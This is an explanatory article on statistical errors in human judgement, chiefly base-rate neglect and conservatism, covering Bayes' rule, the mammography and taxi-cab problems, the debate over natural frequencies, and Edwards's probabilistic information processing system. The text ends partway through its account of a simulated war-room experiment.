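# Statistical errors in human judgement and the formal methods used against them

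## What counts as a statistical error of judgement

A statistical error of judgement is a mistake in drawing a conclusion from data, not a mistake in the data themselves. Doctors risk such errors when they read a test result, jurors when they hear that a coincidence would be very unlikely if the defendant were innocent, and scientists when they decide what an experiment has shown. Psychologists have studied these judgements in the laboratory since the 1950s and have found mistakes that recur across people and settings. Statisticians and scientists have developed formal methods that can prevent some of them. For example, people can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much new evidence should change a probability, and researchers can preregister a study by publicly committing to a plan of analysis before they see their data.

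Three errors occur often. In base-rate neglect, people give too little weight to the base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant population before any evidence about the individual case. In confirmation bias, people seek, read or recall evidence in ways that favour what they already believe. In the sharpshooter fallacy, people choose a hypothesis to fit a pattern they have already seen in the data, then judge it as if it had been a prediction.

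### Errors and standards of correctness

A kitchen scale that reads a few grams high on one weighing and a few grams low on the next has a random error, and the average of many weighings will be close to the truth. If the scale reads 20 grams high every time, the error is systematic, and averaging does not remove it. Psychologists call a systematic error a bias. A bias can change direction, as long as the direction depends on the circumstances and not on chance. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, give the example of distance. People judge an object's distance partly by how sharp it looks, which works fairly well because distant objects look hazier. But they often overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when it is good.

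Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *The study of statistical intuitions*, count a judgement as an error if it conflicts with an established fact, such as the measured length of a line, or with an accepted rule of arithmetic, logic or statistics. Their 1974 article includes a question that can be answered from the statistics of samples. About 45 babies are born each day in a town's larger hospital and about 15 in its smaller one. Over a year, which hospital records more days on which over 60 per cent of the babies are boys? Of 95 undergraduates, 53 answered that the two would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the hospitals. The right answer is the smaller hospital, because the percentage of boys tends to be further from 50 in small samples. If boys and girls are equally likely, the smaller hospital should have about 55 such days a year and the larger about 25.

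An answer that breaks a rule is not always an error, because the person may have misunderstood the question or the experimenter may have misread the answer. Kahneman and Tversky also separate people who do not accept a rule from people who accept it but fail to apply it. One of the two asked squash players whether the better player has a better chance in a game to 9 points or in a game to 15. All of them knew some statistics, but most answered that it made no difference. When they heard the argument that a fluke result is less likely in a long game, just as it is in a large sample, nearly all agreed at once that they had been mistaken. Error is harder to judge when people hear the argument for a rule and still reject it. Whether they are wrong then depends entirely on the choice of standard, which is often in dispute, according to the survey chapter *Judgment and Decision Making*.

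### Bayes' rule from a table of counts

The usual standard for judgements of probability is Bayes' rule, which follows from simple counting. Tversky and Kahneman describe a man called Steve, who is shy, tidy and fond of detail, and ask how people judge his likely occupation. People go by how closely he resembles the stereotype of, say, a librarian, but this resemblance does not reflect the fact that farmers greatly outnumber librarians. To use invented numbers, suppose a district has 50 male librarians and 1,000 male farmers, and the description fits 40 per cent of the librarians but only 10 per cent of the farmers. It then fits 20 librarians and 100 farmers, so a man from these two groups who fits the description has a one in six chance of being a librarian.

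| | Description fits | Description does not fit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Librarians | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Farmers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 120 | 930 | 1,050 |

The description fits 120 men, of whom 20 are librarians, so the probability that Steve is a librarian is 1 in 6. Stated as odds, that is 20 to 100, or 1 to 5. Each of these two counts is a total multiplied by a proportion: 20 is 50 × 0.4, and 100 is 1,000 × 0.1. Separating the totals from the proportions gives

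20/100 = (50/1,000) × (0.4/0.1), or 1/5 = 1/20 × 4.

The 1/5 on the left is the posterior odds, meaning the odds on the hypothesis after taking the evidence into account. The 1/20 is the prior odds, which hold before the evidence and which here come straight from the base rate. The 4 is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Nothing in the argument depends on these particular numbers. For any hypothesis H and evidence E, writing P(H | E) for the probability of H given E,

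P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The description of Steve is good evidence that he is a librarian, since it multiplies the odds by four, but there are twenty farmers to every librarian. Someone who confidently answers "librarian" has used the likelihood ratio and left out the prior odds.

The odds form is convenient when evidence arrives in pieces, because each independent piece multiplies the odds. Tversky and Kahneman use an urn of red and white balls, two thirds of one colour and one third of the other, with either colour equally likely to be the majority. A red ball has a probability of 2/3 if the urn is mostly red and 1/3 if it is mostly white. If each ball goes back before the next draw, each red ball therefore doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red, and each white ball halves them.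 Drawing 4 red and 1 white gives three net doublings, or odds of 8 to 1. Drawing 12 red and 8 white gives four, or 16 to 1. Most people feel that the first sample is much stronger evidence, because 80 per cent of it is red, compared with 60 per cent of the second. Their estimates in such problems also fall well short of the correct odds, an error called conservatism.

### P-values and false positives

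Researchers in many sciences report a different number, the p-value. It is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By a common convention, a result counts as statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. People often misread a p-value of 0.03 as a 3 per cent chance that there is no real effect, and therefore a 97 per cent chance that the researcher's hypothesis is true. An example with a drawer of coins shows why this is wrong.

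Suppose a drawer holds 1,000 coins, of which 992 are fair and 8 have two heads. Someone takes out a coin, suspects that it has two heads, tosses it five times and gets five heads. A fair coin does this with probability 1/32, so the p-value is about 0.03. If every coin in the drawer were tossed five times, all 8 two-headed coins would give five heads, and on average 31 of the fair ones would too (992/32 = 31). Of the 39 coins with this significant result, 31 would be fair. The chance that the suspect coin is fair is therefore about 79 per cent, but someone who mistook the p-value for that chance would put it at 3 per cent.

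Those 31 coins are false positives, meaning that the test indicates an effect that does not exist. Their share of the positive results depends on the base rate, which the p-value does not take into account. If the drawer held no two-headed coins, five heads would still give a p-value of 0.03, and every such result would be a false positive. *Unintentional Lies in the Media* (Utts, 2010) gives a published example, a 2008 study claiming that mothers who eat breakfast cereal are more likely to have boys. The statistician Stan Young and colleagues reanalysed the finding in 2009 and concluded that it was almost surely a false positive.

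### The problem that Bayes and Laplace were solving

Bayes' rule is named after Thomas Bayes, a Nonconformist minister who died in 1761. His friend Richard Price found an essay on probability among his papers and sent it to the Royal Society in London, where it was read in December 1763. In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Bayes set out to reason backwards from results to the chance that produced them. He asked how probable it is that an event's chance of happening in a single trial lies between two stated limits, given only how often the event has happened and failed to happen.

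To solve it, Bayes imagined a level table. Someone throws a ball on to it and draws a line through where the ball stops. They then throw a second ball many times, counting each throw as a success if the ball stops on one particular side of the line. The number of successes gives information about where the line is. The essay's fifth proposition contains the key step for the rule, which is that once the second of two events has happened, the probability of the first is the probability of both divided by the probability of the second. In Steve's case that is 20/1,050 divided by 120/1,050, or 1 in 6.

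In the covering letter, Price argued that the solution helps to show when a regularity in nature comes from stable causes and not from chance, and so supports the argument for an intelligent creator. Stigler (2013), in *The True Title of Bayes's Essay*, points out that the separate copies Price had printed bore a much bolder title, *A Method of Calculating the Exact Probability of All Conclusions founded on Induction*. In 1767 Price used the result against the philosopher David Hume, who had argued that no report of a miracle outweighs the miracle's improbability. It is less certain that Bayes shared this religious aim. Stigler thinks it likely but calls it the most speculative step in the story, while *Mr. Bayes and the classics* (2022) traces Bayes's interest to the 1738 edition of Abraham De Moivre's *The Doctrine of Chances*.

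In 1774, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace took up the problem of determining the probability of causes from events. Gill (2021) quotes the passage stating this aim in *Laplace's "Memoire sur la Probabilite des Causes par le Evenemens"*. In *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, Stigler (1986) calls Laplace's work the first widely read treatment, and the historian Todhunter credits Laplace with stating the general principle in the form it has kept.

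Price and Laplace both knew that ordinary people's judgement goes wrong, but none of this work set out to correct it. In the same letter, Price remarked that reasoning from experience probably causes many errors, and that a clearer account of the force of such reasoning might prevent some of them. Laplace went further in a later book, the *Essai philosophique sur les probabilités*. *Laplace's theories of cognitive illusions, heuristics, and biases* (Miller and Gelman, 2018) finds in that book many of the ideas about faulty intuition that psychologists developed in the 1970s. In *Comment*, Kahneman and Bar-Hillel (2020) accept that Laplace anticipated the reports of the 1970s by 150 years.

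### Two kinds of experiment, two views of human judgement

Psychologists began testing people against Bayes' rule in the 1960s, and at first the results were encouraging. Ward Edwards and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked people to imagine two bags of 100 poker chips, one with 70 red and 30 blue chips and the other with the colours reversed. A coin toss determined which bag was used. Participants then saw 12 chips from it, one at a time, and after each chip gave a new probability that the bag was the mostly red one. After the last chip they learned which bag it was, then repeated the task with another.

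In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments on people's intuitive statistics. They found that people responded to the right variables and in the right direction, and concluded that statistical theory gives "a good first approximation for a psychological theory of inference" (quoted in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *Behavioral Decision Theory*, 1977).

Seven years later Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people rely instead on a few heuristics, or rules of thumb, which are usually useful but sometimes lead to "severe and systematic errors". In one experiment people read short personality sketches, supposedly of individuals picked at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each was to be an engineer. Some readers were told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that it had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The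 correct likelihood ratio for a given sketch is unknown, but it is the same for both sets of readers and cancels out when their odds are compared. Their odds should therefore differ by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, but the two sets of readers gave nearly the same answers. Both put the probability at one half for a sketch written to contain no useful information, though they had correctly answered 70 and 30 per cent when given no sketch.

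The view changed so quickly that Slovic and colleagues joked that a psychologist who fell asleep after reading Peterson and Beach would wake up startled. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, argue that the two traditions reached different answers partly because people learned from samples in the older experiments but read descriptions in the newer ones. They coded the methods of 604 experiments, starting with those in the 1967 review and those in the four articles by Kahneman and Tversky that underlie the 1974 paper.

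| | Experiments in the 1967 review | Kahneman and Tversky, 1971–1973 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Included practice | 40% | 7% |
| Used objects physically present | 66% | 3% |
| Offered payment or another incentive | 37% | 33% |
| Median number of responses per person | 77.5 | 3 |

Incentives were about equally common, and Lejarraga and Hertwig found no difference in the participants or the type of task that would explain the opposite conclusions. Later researchers mostly kept to written descriptions. These were cheap to run, and reports of poor performance also drew more citations. Morais and Hertwig, in *Experimental Methods Are Not Neutral Tools*, cite an analysis of articles from 1972 to 1981 in which such reports were almost six times as likely to be cited as reports of good performance.

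The original studies cannot show whether the difference in method caused the difference in results, because Edwards plotted hundreds of judgements for each person while Kahneman and Tversky reported one typical answer for a whole group. Experiments that present the same problem both as written statistics and as a sequence of cases give better evidence. In one by Schulze and Hertwig, adults who read the statistics gave the correct posterior probability in 18 per cent of their responses, and adults who learned from a sequence of cases did so in 79 per cent. In a separate study of 160 younger and older adults, Armstrong and Spaniol found errors about five times larger with written statistics.

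The effect is large, but it does not prove that people carry out Bayes' rule in their heads. Someone who has watched the cases can answer by remembering roughly how many of the relevant ones turned out each way, as in the column of 120 men above, without multiplying anything. Lejarraga and Hertwig add that experience has biases of its own. People who learn from samples tend to give rare events too little weight, while people who read descriptions tend to give them too much. The two researchers also allow that random error may explain part of the conflict, since noisy estimates drift towards the middle of the scale and can look like a bias in either direction, depending on the numbers in the problem.

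Tversky and Kahneman also argued against relying on experience. Everyone meets countless samples in life, yet very few people discover for themselves that small samples vary more than large ones, because nobody sorts everyday events in a way that would reveal it. By 1982, however, Kahneman and Tversky said explicitly that people get some of these problems right, and that the same rule can seem compelling in one setting and go unnoticed in another.

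Outside the laboratory, people learn statistics both from experience and from stated figures. In a 1981 study that Lejarraga and Hertwig cite, physicians who had learned from experience how rare pneumonia was relied heavily on that base rate in their diagnoses. Someone reading the leaflet in a packet of medicine has only the figures.

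## The medical test problem: neglect of base rates

Two figures describe the accuracy of a medical test. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of people with the disease who test positive. The false positive rate is the share of people without the disease who test positive. A patient who tests positive wants to know how likely they are to have the disease. That likelihood depends on both figures and the base rate, or prevalence, which many people leave out when they estimate it.

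The standard example comes from Eddy's *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (1982), a study of how physicians use mammograms (breast X-rays) to decide whether a woman with a breast mass needs a biopsy. Later researchers adapted the problem to routine screening. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* uses a version in which 1 per cent of the women screened have breast cancer. The chance of a positive mammogram is 80 per cent for a woman with cancer and 9.6 per cent for a woman without it. The task is to estimate the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer.

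### Working out the answer

With a base rate of 1 per cent, the prior odds on cancer are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of a positive mammogram is 80/9.6, or about 8.3. Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds = (1/99) × (80/9.6) ≈ 0.084.

Odds of 0.084 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.084/1.084, or about 7.8 per cent.

Imagining 1,000 women at the screening clinic gives the same answer. Ten have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 (9.6 per cent) test positive.

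| | Positive mammogram | Negative mammogram | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer | 95 | 895 | 990 |
| Total | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

So 103 women have a positive mammogram and 8 of them have cancer, again about 7.8 per cent. The test is informative, since a positive result raises the probability of cancer almost eightfold, but that probability starts at only 1 per cent. In a group where 10 per cent of women have cancer, the same result would raise the probability to 48 per cent.

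### What physicians answered

About 95 out of 100 physicians told Eddy that the probability was around 75 per cent, according to an article from the Association for Psychological Science. *Explaining computation of predictive values* puts their answers between 70 and 80 per cent. The answer 75 per cent would be right if about 26 per cent of the women had cancer, but the physicians knew that the figure was 1 per cent. Eddy called the sample informal, so it is a poor guide to the exact share of doctors who make the mistake.

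Their answers are close to the detection rate, the 80 per cent probability that a woman with cancer tests positive. This suggests that many of them confused it with the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer, which is 7.8 per cent. Medical students and professionals often mix these up, according to *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students’ estimation*. Lawyers call a similar confusion the prosecutor's fallacy.

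Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) had already found large errors with a shorter question. They told 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals that a disease has a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and that the test for it has a false positive rate of 5 per cent, then asked for the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease. If the test catches every case, 1,000 people will include one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2 per cent. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, while 27 said 95 per cent. The wording may have misled some of them, because someone who takes "false positive rate" to mean the share of positive results that are wrong will logically conclude that the other 95 per cent are right.

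Later studies used fuller wording and still found few correct answers. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites work by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which clinicians got such problems right in only 10 per cent of cases. But a wrong answer does not show how the doctor reached it. The doctor may have misread a term, or may have understood everything and thought the base rate irrelevant. To measure how much weight people give to a base rate, an experimenter has to change it and keep everything else the same.

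### Engineers, lawyers and graduate students

In the engineer and lawyer experiment, reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave the same five sketches to two groups. One group of 85 people read that the 100 professionals were 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other group, of 86, read that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone could earn a bonus for answers close to those of an expert panel. One sketch described Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who had no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

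On average, the group with 30 engineers put the probability that a sketch described an engineer at 50 per cent, and the group with 70 engineers put it at 55. By Bayes' rule, if the first group gives a sketch 50 per cent, the second should give it 84. The five-point difference was statistically significant, so people gave the base rate some weight, but they came much closer to ignoring it than to using it properly.

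Kahneman and Tversky explained this by representativeness, their name for judging probability by resemblance, as people do when they guess that Steve is a librarian. They tested the idea more directly with a sketch of Tom W., an orderly and rather unsociable student who liked science fiction and bad puns. One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how much Tom resembled the typical student in each. A second group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. A third group never saw the sketch and estimated the share of all graduate students in each field.

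The rankings by likelihood and by resemblance were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between likelihood and the estimated base rates was −0.65, so people tended to rank the larger fields as less likely. Over 95 per cent of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in the combined field of humanities and education, although the third group estimated that the combined field had about three times as many students. The sketch supposedly came from a type of personality test whose predictions the psychology students expected to be right only 23 per cent of the time, so they should have stayed close to the base rates.

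### The taxi-cab problem

Resemblance cannot be the whole explanation, because people make the same error in problems without stereotypes. Kahneman and Tversky devised one in which a taxi hits someone at night and drives off. Of the city's taxis, 85 per cent are Blue and 15 per cent are Green. A witness says the taxi was Green, and tests show that this witness identifies either colour correctly 80 per cent of the time in similar light. The task is to estimate the probability that the taxi was Green.

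Out of 100 taxis, 15 are Green, and the witness would correctly call 12 of them Green. The witness would also call 17 of the 85 Blue ones Green by mistake. The probability that a taxi the witness calls Green is Green is therefore 12 in 29, or 41 per cent. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave the problem to 52 people. Their median answer was 80 per cent, and only about a tenth gave an answer near 41 per cent.

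The witness's 80 per cent accuracy is an average over both answers the witness might give, so it is not the chance that the witness is right once the court knows which colour the witness named. The taxi is Blue 96 per cent of the time (68 out of 71) when this witness says "Blue", but it is Green only 41 per cent of the time when the witness says "Green".

The error persisted across many versions of the problem. Researchers reversed the order of the information, changed the proportions and replaced the numbers with phrases such as "most of the cabs", but the typical answer still relied on the witness alone. Don Lyon and Paul Slovic showed people three arguments, one for using only the base rate, one for using only the witness and one, the correct one, for using both. Half of the participants chose the argument for using only the witness.

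Bar-Hillel concluded that people leave out base rates because they think them irrelevant. On this account, people rank information by how relevant it seems. If one piece seems clearly more relevant, they rely on it alone, and if two seem equally relevant, they combine them. People can combine uncertain evidence. When one witness with 80 per cent accuracy said "Green" and another with 70 per cent accuracy said "Blue", about half of those asked put the chance that the taxi was green at 55 per cent. This is midway between the 80 and 30 per cent implied by each witness alone, and it still ignores the number of taxis of each colour.

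Information usually seems more relevant when it concerns the particular case rather than a whole population, or when it suggests a cause. To show the second effect, Bar-Hillel kept the numbers from the taxi problem but made the base rate causal. A pumping station has two nearly identical motors. Motor A caused 85 per cent of past breakdowns and motor B caused 15 per cent. After a new breakdown, a device that identifies the faulty motor correctly four times in five points to B. The median estimate of the probability that B was to blame was 40 per cent, close to the correct figure of 41. A record of breakdowns suggests that motor A is in poor condition, whereas the number of Blue taxis in a city is no evidence of how they are driven.

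Making the evidence about the case seem less relevant can have a similar effect. In another version, the victim did not see the taxi's colour but heard an intercom, which 80 per cent of Green taxis and 20 per cent of Blue ones had. The median answer was 48 per cent. But across the seven problems of these two kinds that Bar-Hillel wrote, the medians ranged from 38 to 75 per cent, and 80 was still the most common answer. The account also has no independent measure of relevance, so it is hard to predict which base rates people will use.

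### How general is the neglect?

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, became the best-known critic of this research. The base rate in the engineer and lawyer problem matters only if someone really picked the sketches at random. Participants had to take this on trust, but Kahneman and Tversky had in fact written sketches to fit the stereotypes. People also have little practice with this kind of random selection. Someone guessing the profession of a guest at a university dean's birthday party, for example, should not start from how common each profession is in the whole country, because the dean did not invite guests at random.

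Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, therefore let some participants make the draw. They saw ten sheets of paper, three marked E for engineer and seven marked L for lawyer, or the other way round. The experimenter folded the sheets and shook them in an urn, and the participant drew one and read the sketch on it. Every sheet in the urn carried the same sketch, so that all participants would judge the same sketches. Other participants only read that the choice was random. For these readers, changing the base rate moved the average answer by 9.8 percentage points, about twice as much as in the original study. For those who drew the sheets, it moved the average answer by 17.3 points. Their answers still differed from those given by Bayes' rule by 10.1 points on average, compared with 18.4 for the readers.

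In a second experiment, people judged whether a football team had won a match, given the half-time score and the number of matches it had won that season. Most people have some experience of this kind of prediction, and the participants' answers were indistinguishable from those of Bayes' rule. Gigerenzer and colleagues concluded that how much people use base rates varies continuously with a problem's content and presentation. Gigerenzer later claimed that neglect of base rates disappears when people do the drawing themselves.

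Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that the 1988 data contradict that claim. Even with visible draws, the answers for all six sketches departed from Bayes' rule in the direction Kahneman and Tversky had predicted, by between 6.6 and 15.5 points. Other researchers had found that participants gave base rates too little weight when they drew numbered balls from a bingo cage. Experience does not always help either. Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower had people diagnose 250 imaginary patients, with feedback after each one. One disease was three times as common as the other, but when asked afterwards how often each symptom meant the rare disease, participants answered as if the two were equally common. Schulze and Hertwig's participants, by contrast, did much better after seeing a sequence of cases, so the effect of experience must depend on details of the task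 that neither study isolates.

The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Kahneman and Tversky agreed that people often use base rates far more than participants did in the 1973 experiment. In their summary, people generally give stated base rates too little weight but do not ignore them. Gigerenzer's figures fit that summary well, at least for the problem about engineers and lawyers.

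*The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (Koehler, 1996) reviewed the literature and concluded that researchers had oversold the error, since people nearly always make some use of base rates. Koehler also doubted whether textbook problems reveal much about judgement outside the laboratory. Such problems give one exact base rate to be taken as correct, whereas real base rates may be vague, out of date or drawn from the wrong population, and people may have good reason to discount them. The physicians who relied on their own experience of how rare pneumonia was are evidence for Koehler's view.

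The right population for the base rate is also not always obvious. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised this problem in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), a commentary on Koehler's article. He separated cases in which people are rationally required to adopt a base rate as their probability from cases in which they are merely permitted to. Eddy's original patient had a breast mass, so the relevant base rate for her is how often such masses are malignant, not the rate of cancer among all women at a screening clinic. Similarly, Bar-Hillel noted that a court should prefer the share of Blue taxis in the part of town where the accident happened, if it is known.

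These are good reasons for caution about real diagnoses and trials, but they do not justify most of the answers in the experiments. A person who distrusts a stated base rate of 1 per cent might reasonably use 2 or 5 per cent instead. Eddy's physicians answered as if the rate were 26 per cent, and the people judging engineers and lawyers barely changed their answers when the proportions were reversed.

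*Reply to PCIRR decision letter reviews #609* describes a research team's plan to repeat all seven studies in the 1973 paper, including the one with engineers and lawyers, with 800 people recruited online. Referees review the plan before data collection begins. The team simulated the statistical results in the draft to prepare the analysis, so they are not evidence for either side.

### Natural frequencies

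In 1995 Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage proposed a remedy designed for problems like the mammography one, which was to replace the percentages with natural frequencies. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* defines these as counts that preserve base rates. The problem then reads as follows. Ten of every 1,000 women have breast cancer. Eight of these 10 have a positive mammogram, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. How many of the women with a positive mammogram have cancer?

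With percentages, the sum is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096).

With natural frequencies, it is

8 / (8 + 95).

When the problem is stated in counts, the reader does not have to multiply by the base rate because the counts already include it. The number of women with cancer who test positive, 8, is small because cancer is rare. The number without cancer who test positive, 95, is large because most women do not have it. A reader can forget that 10 women in 1,000 have cancer and still get the right answer, 8 out of 103.

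Counts do not help in this way if each group has its own total. Suppose a leaflet reports that 800 of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and 96 of every 1,000 without it. These figures do not show how many women are in each group, so a reader who divides 800 by 896 will wrongly conclude that 89 per cent of women who test positive have cancer.

In their original experiments, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that students reached the correct answer by a correct method in 16 per cent of cases with percentages and 46 per cent with natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined two decades of such studies in a meta-analysis and found a smaller improvement, from 4 per cent to 24 per cent, which means that about three quarters of people still fail even with natural frequencies.

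*Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) examined people's written calculations to find out why most of them fail even when a problem is stated in natural frequencies, or counts. Each of 180 students at the University of Regensburg received one problem in percentages and one in counts. In one of the problems, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle marks, and so do 190 of the others. The proportion of people with needle marks who are addicted is therefore 10 out of 200, or 5 per cent, but many students turned the counts back into probabilities and got lost in the longer calculation. Students made this conversion in 49 per cent of the problems stated in counts, but converted percentages into counts, which would have helped them, in only 18 per cent of the problems stated in percentages.

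| Format of the problem | Format the student used | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 61% |
| Percentages | Natural frequencies | 53% |
| Percentages | Percentages | 13% |
| Natural frequencies | Percentages | 9% |

Weber and colleagues attribute the habit to schooling. German pupils spend years calculating with probabilities, and people often stick to a method they have practised even when an easier one is available. Some students may also have felt that counts were not proper mathematics. However, the students chose their own method, so those who used counts may have done better partly because they were better at such problems. There must be other obstacles besides habit, since 39 per cent of the answers were wrong even when both the problem and the calculation used counts.

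### Evolution or nested sets

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave an evolutionary explanation for the success of natural frequencies. For most of human history, people learned how often things occur together by encountering cases one at a time and remembering roughly how many there had been. Probabilities and percentages are only a few centuries old. If the mind evolved to work with counts, it should handle a problem better when the numbers are presented as counts.

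Other psychologists prefer the nested-sets explanation, which makes no claim about evolution. They argue that counts help because they make it easy to see how groups fit inside one another. The 8 women with cancer and a positive result are part of the 10 with cancer, and also part of the 103 with a positive result. If this explanation is right, anything that makes these relations clear should help, even if it does not involve counting people, and tree diagrams and divided squares do improve answers.

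Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez (2001) tested the two explanations with problems about a single person's chances. In the mammography example, a woman would have 10 chances in 1,000 of having cancer, and 8 of those 10 chances would go with a positive result. Nobody can have counted one woman's chances from experience, yet participants did about as well with them as with counts of people. Hoffrage, Gigerenzer and colleagues replied in 2002 that such chances are natural frequencies in different words, because the numbers have the same structure and lead to the same short calculation. They are right, but they concede much of the argument. If the structure of the numbers is enough to explain the results, the results do not require the evolutionary explanation, though it may still be right.

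### Teaching medical students

In 2014, a Harvard team repeated Casscells and colleagues' question and got 14 correct answers from 61 people, hardly better than the 11 out of 60 in 1978. According to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, the team recommended that future doctors learn statistics instead of calculus, which they seldom use in practice.

The odds form of Bayes' rule is a serious alternative to teaching natural frequencies, and it needs only one multiplication. A doctor who knows that a positive mammogram has a likelihood ratio of 8.3 can multiply any patient's prior odds by that number. A 2025 trial, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, compared the two formats among 329 students of medicine and psychology. The students worked faster with odds but made more mistakes. They found the correct probability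 after one positive test in 21.6 per cent of cases with odds and likelihood ratios, and in 36.2 per cent with natural frequencies. Among the psychology students alone, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

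## Poker chips and diagnosis by computer: leaving the arithmetic to a machine

A doctor who knows the likelihood ratio of a test result still has to multiply the prior odds by it, and many people get that step wrong. In the early 1960s Ward Edwards, the psychologist behind the poker-chip experiments at Michigan, proposed that people judge the strength of each piece of evidence and a computer combine their judgements by Bayes' rule. He wanted to overcome conservatism, people's tendency to revise their probabilities too little.

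### Eight red chips and four blue

In one of Edwards's experiments, a coin toss chose between two bags, so the odds were even at the start. One bag held 70 red chips and 30 blue, and the other held 30 red and 70 blue. Suppose 12 chips were drawn from the chosen bag, each put back before the next draw, and eight were red and four blue. How likely is it that they came from the mostly red bag?

Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, so the odds are

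(7/3)^4 = 2,401/81 ≈ 29.6 to 1,

or a probability of about 97 per cent. People typically answer between 70 and 80 per cent. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013, first published in 1968), Edwards estimated that it takes between two and five observations to change people's opinions as much as one observation should.

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, varied the mixture of chips, the number of draws, the payments for accuracy and how people gave their answers. People were as conservative after many chips as after a few. Even when one colour was ahead by 25 chips, enough to put the correct probability above 99.99 per cent, they answered between 80 and 90 per cent. Paying for accuracy helped a little. People came closest to Bayes' rule when they gave odds on a logarithmic scale, where moving the pointer a given distance always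 multiplies the odds by the same amount.

The size of the error depended on how much each chip revealed. Phillips and Edwards measured the error with an exponent, the power to which people in effect raised the likelihood ratio. An exponent of 1 agrees with Bayes' rule. With an exponent of 0.5, people treat evidence that should multiply the odds by nine as if it multiplied them by three, so they need two observations to change the odds as much as one should. Among 12 people who gave odds on the logarithmic scale, the average exponent was 0.32 for bags with an 85:15 mixture and 0.52 for 70:30. For 55:45 bags it was 1.42, so people gave too much weight to very weak evidence.

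Conservatism might arise because people underestimate what a single chip reveals, or because they understand each chip but combine the evidence from several badly. Edwards thought the second was probably the main cause. Some of the evidence came from a simulated radar task in Phillips, Hays and Edwards (1966), *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference*. Displays gave people all the probabilities they needed, which left only the calculation, but they were still too cautious, answering between 50 and 75 per cent when the correct probability was 95. Edwards concluded that people should never do such arithmetic "when there is a machine handy to do it".

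### How the Edwards system worked

Edwards called the proposal a Probabilistic Information Processing system, or PIP. He had in mind military warning centres, where officers must judge from a stream of inconclusive reports whether an attack is coming, but he thought it would also suit medicine, law and business. Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (1968) stated its purpose in *Probabilistic information processing systems*: such a system "circumvents human conservatism".

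People first list the hypotheses, say war and peace, and the computer starts with some prior odds. When a report arrives, an expert judges whether it is more likely if war is coming or if peace will last, and how many times more likely, but doesn't have to estimate how likely war is. The computer multiplies the current odds on war by this likelihood ratio, and the result becomes the prior odds for the next report. Suppose the odds on war start at 1 to 5 and the expert judges the first report twice as likely if war is coming. The odds become 2 to 5. A second report with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 makes them 3 to 5, and a third, half as likely under war as under peace, brings them down to 3 to 10.

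The designers at first meant to ask for the probability of each report under each hypothesis, but found that they could not estimate these probabilities themselves. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966), a report to the US Air Force, gives the example of a cake at a diplomatic reception. A report that candied flowers surrounded the flag on the cake is more probable than one that specifies candied edelweiss, because it is less detailed. The extra detail is irrelevant to whether there will be war, so it lowers the report's probability by the same factor under both hypotheses and cancels out when one probability is divided by the other. People can therefore ignore such details when they estimate a ratio.

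### The simulated war room

To test the system, Edwards's team invented a world of 1975 with six powers and a 50-page history. Participants played duty officers in the basement of the Pentagon. They compared five possible wars with continued peace, using radar readings, intelligence reports and satellite photographs. The team wrote 777 inconclusive items of evidence and assembled 18 scenarios of 60 items each.

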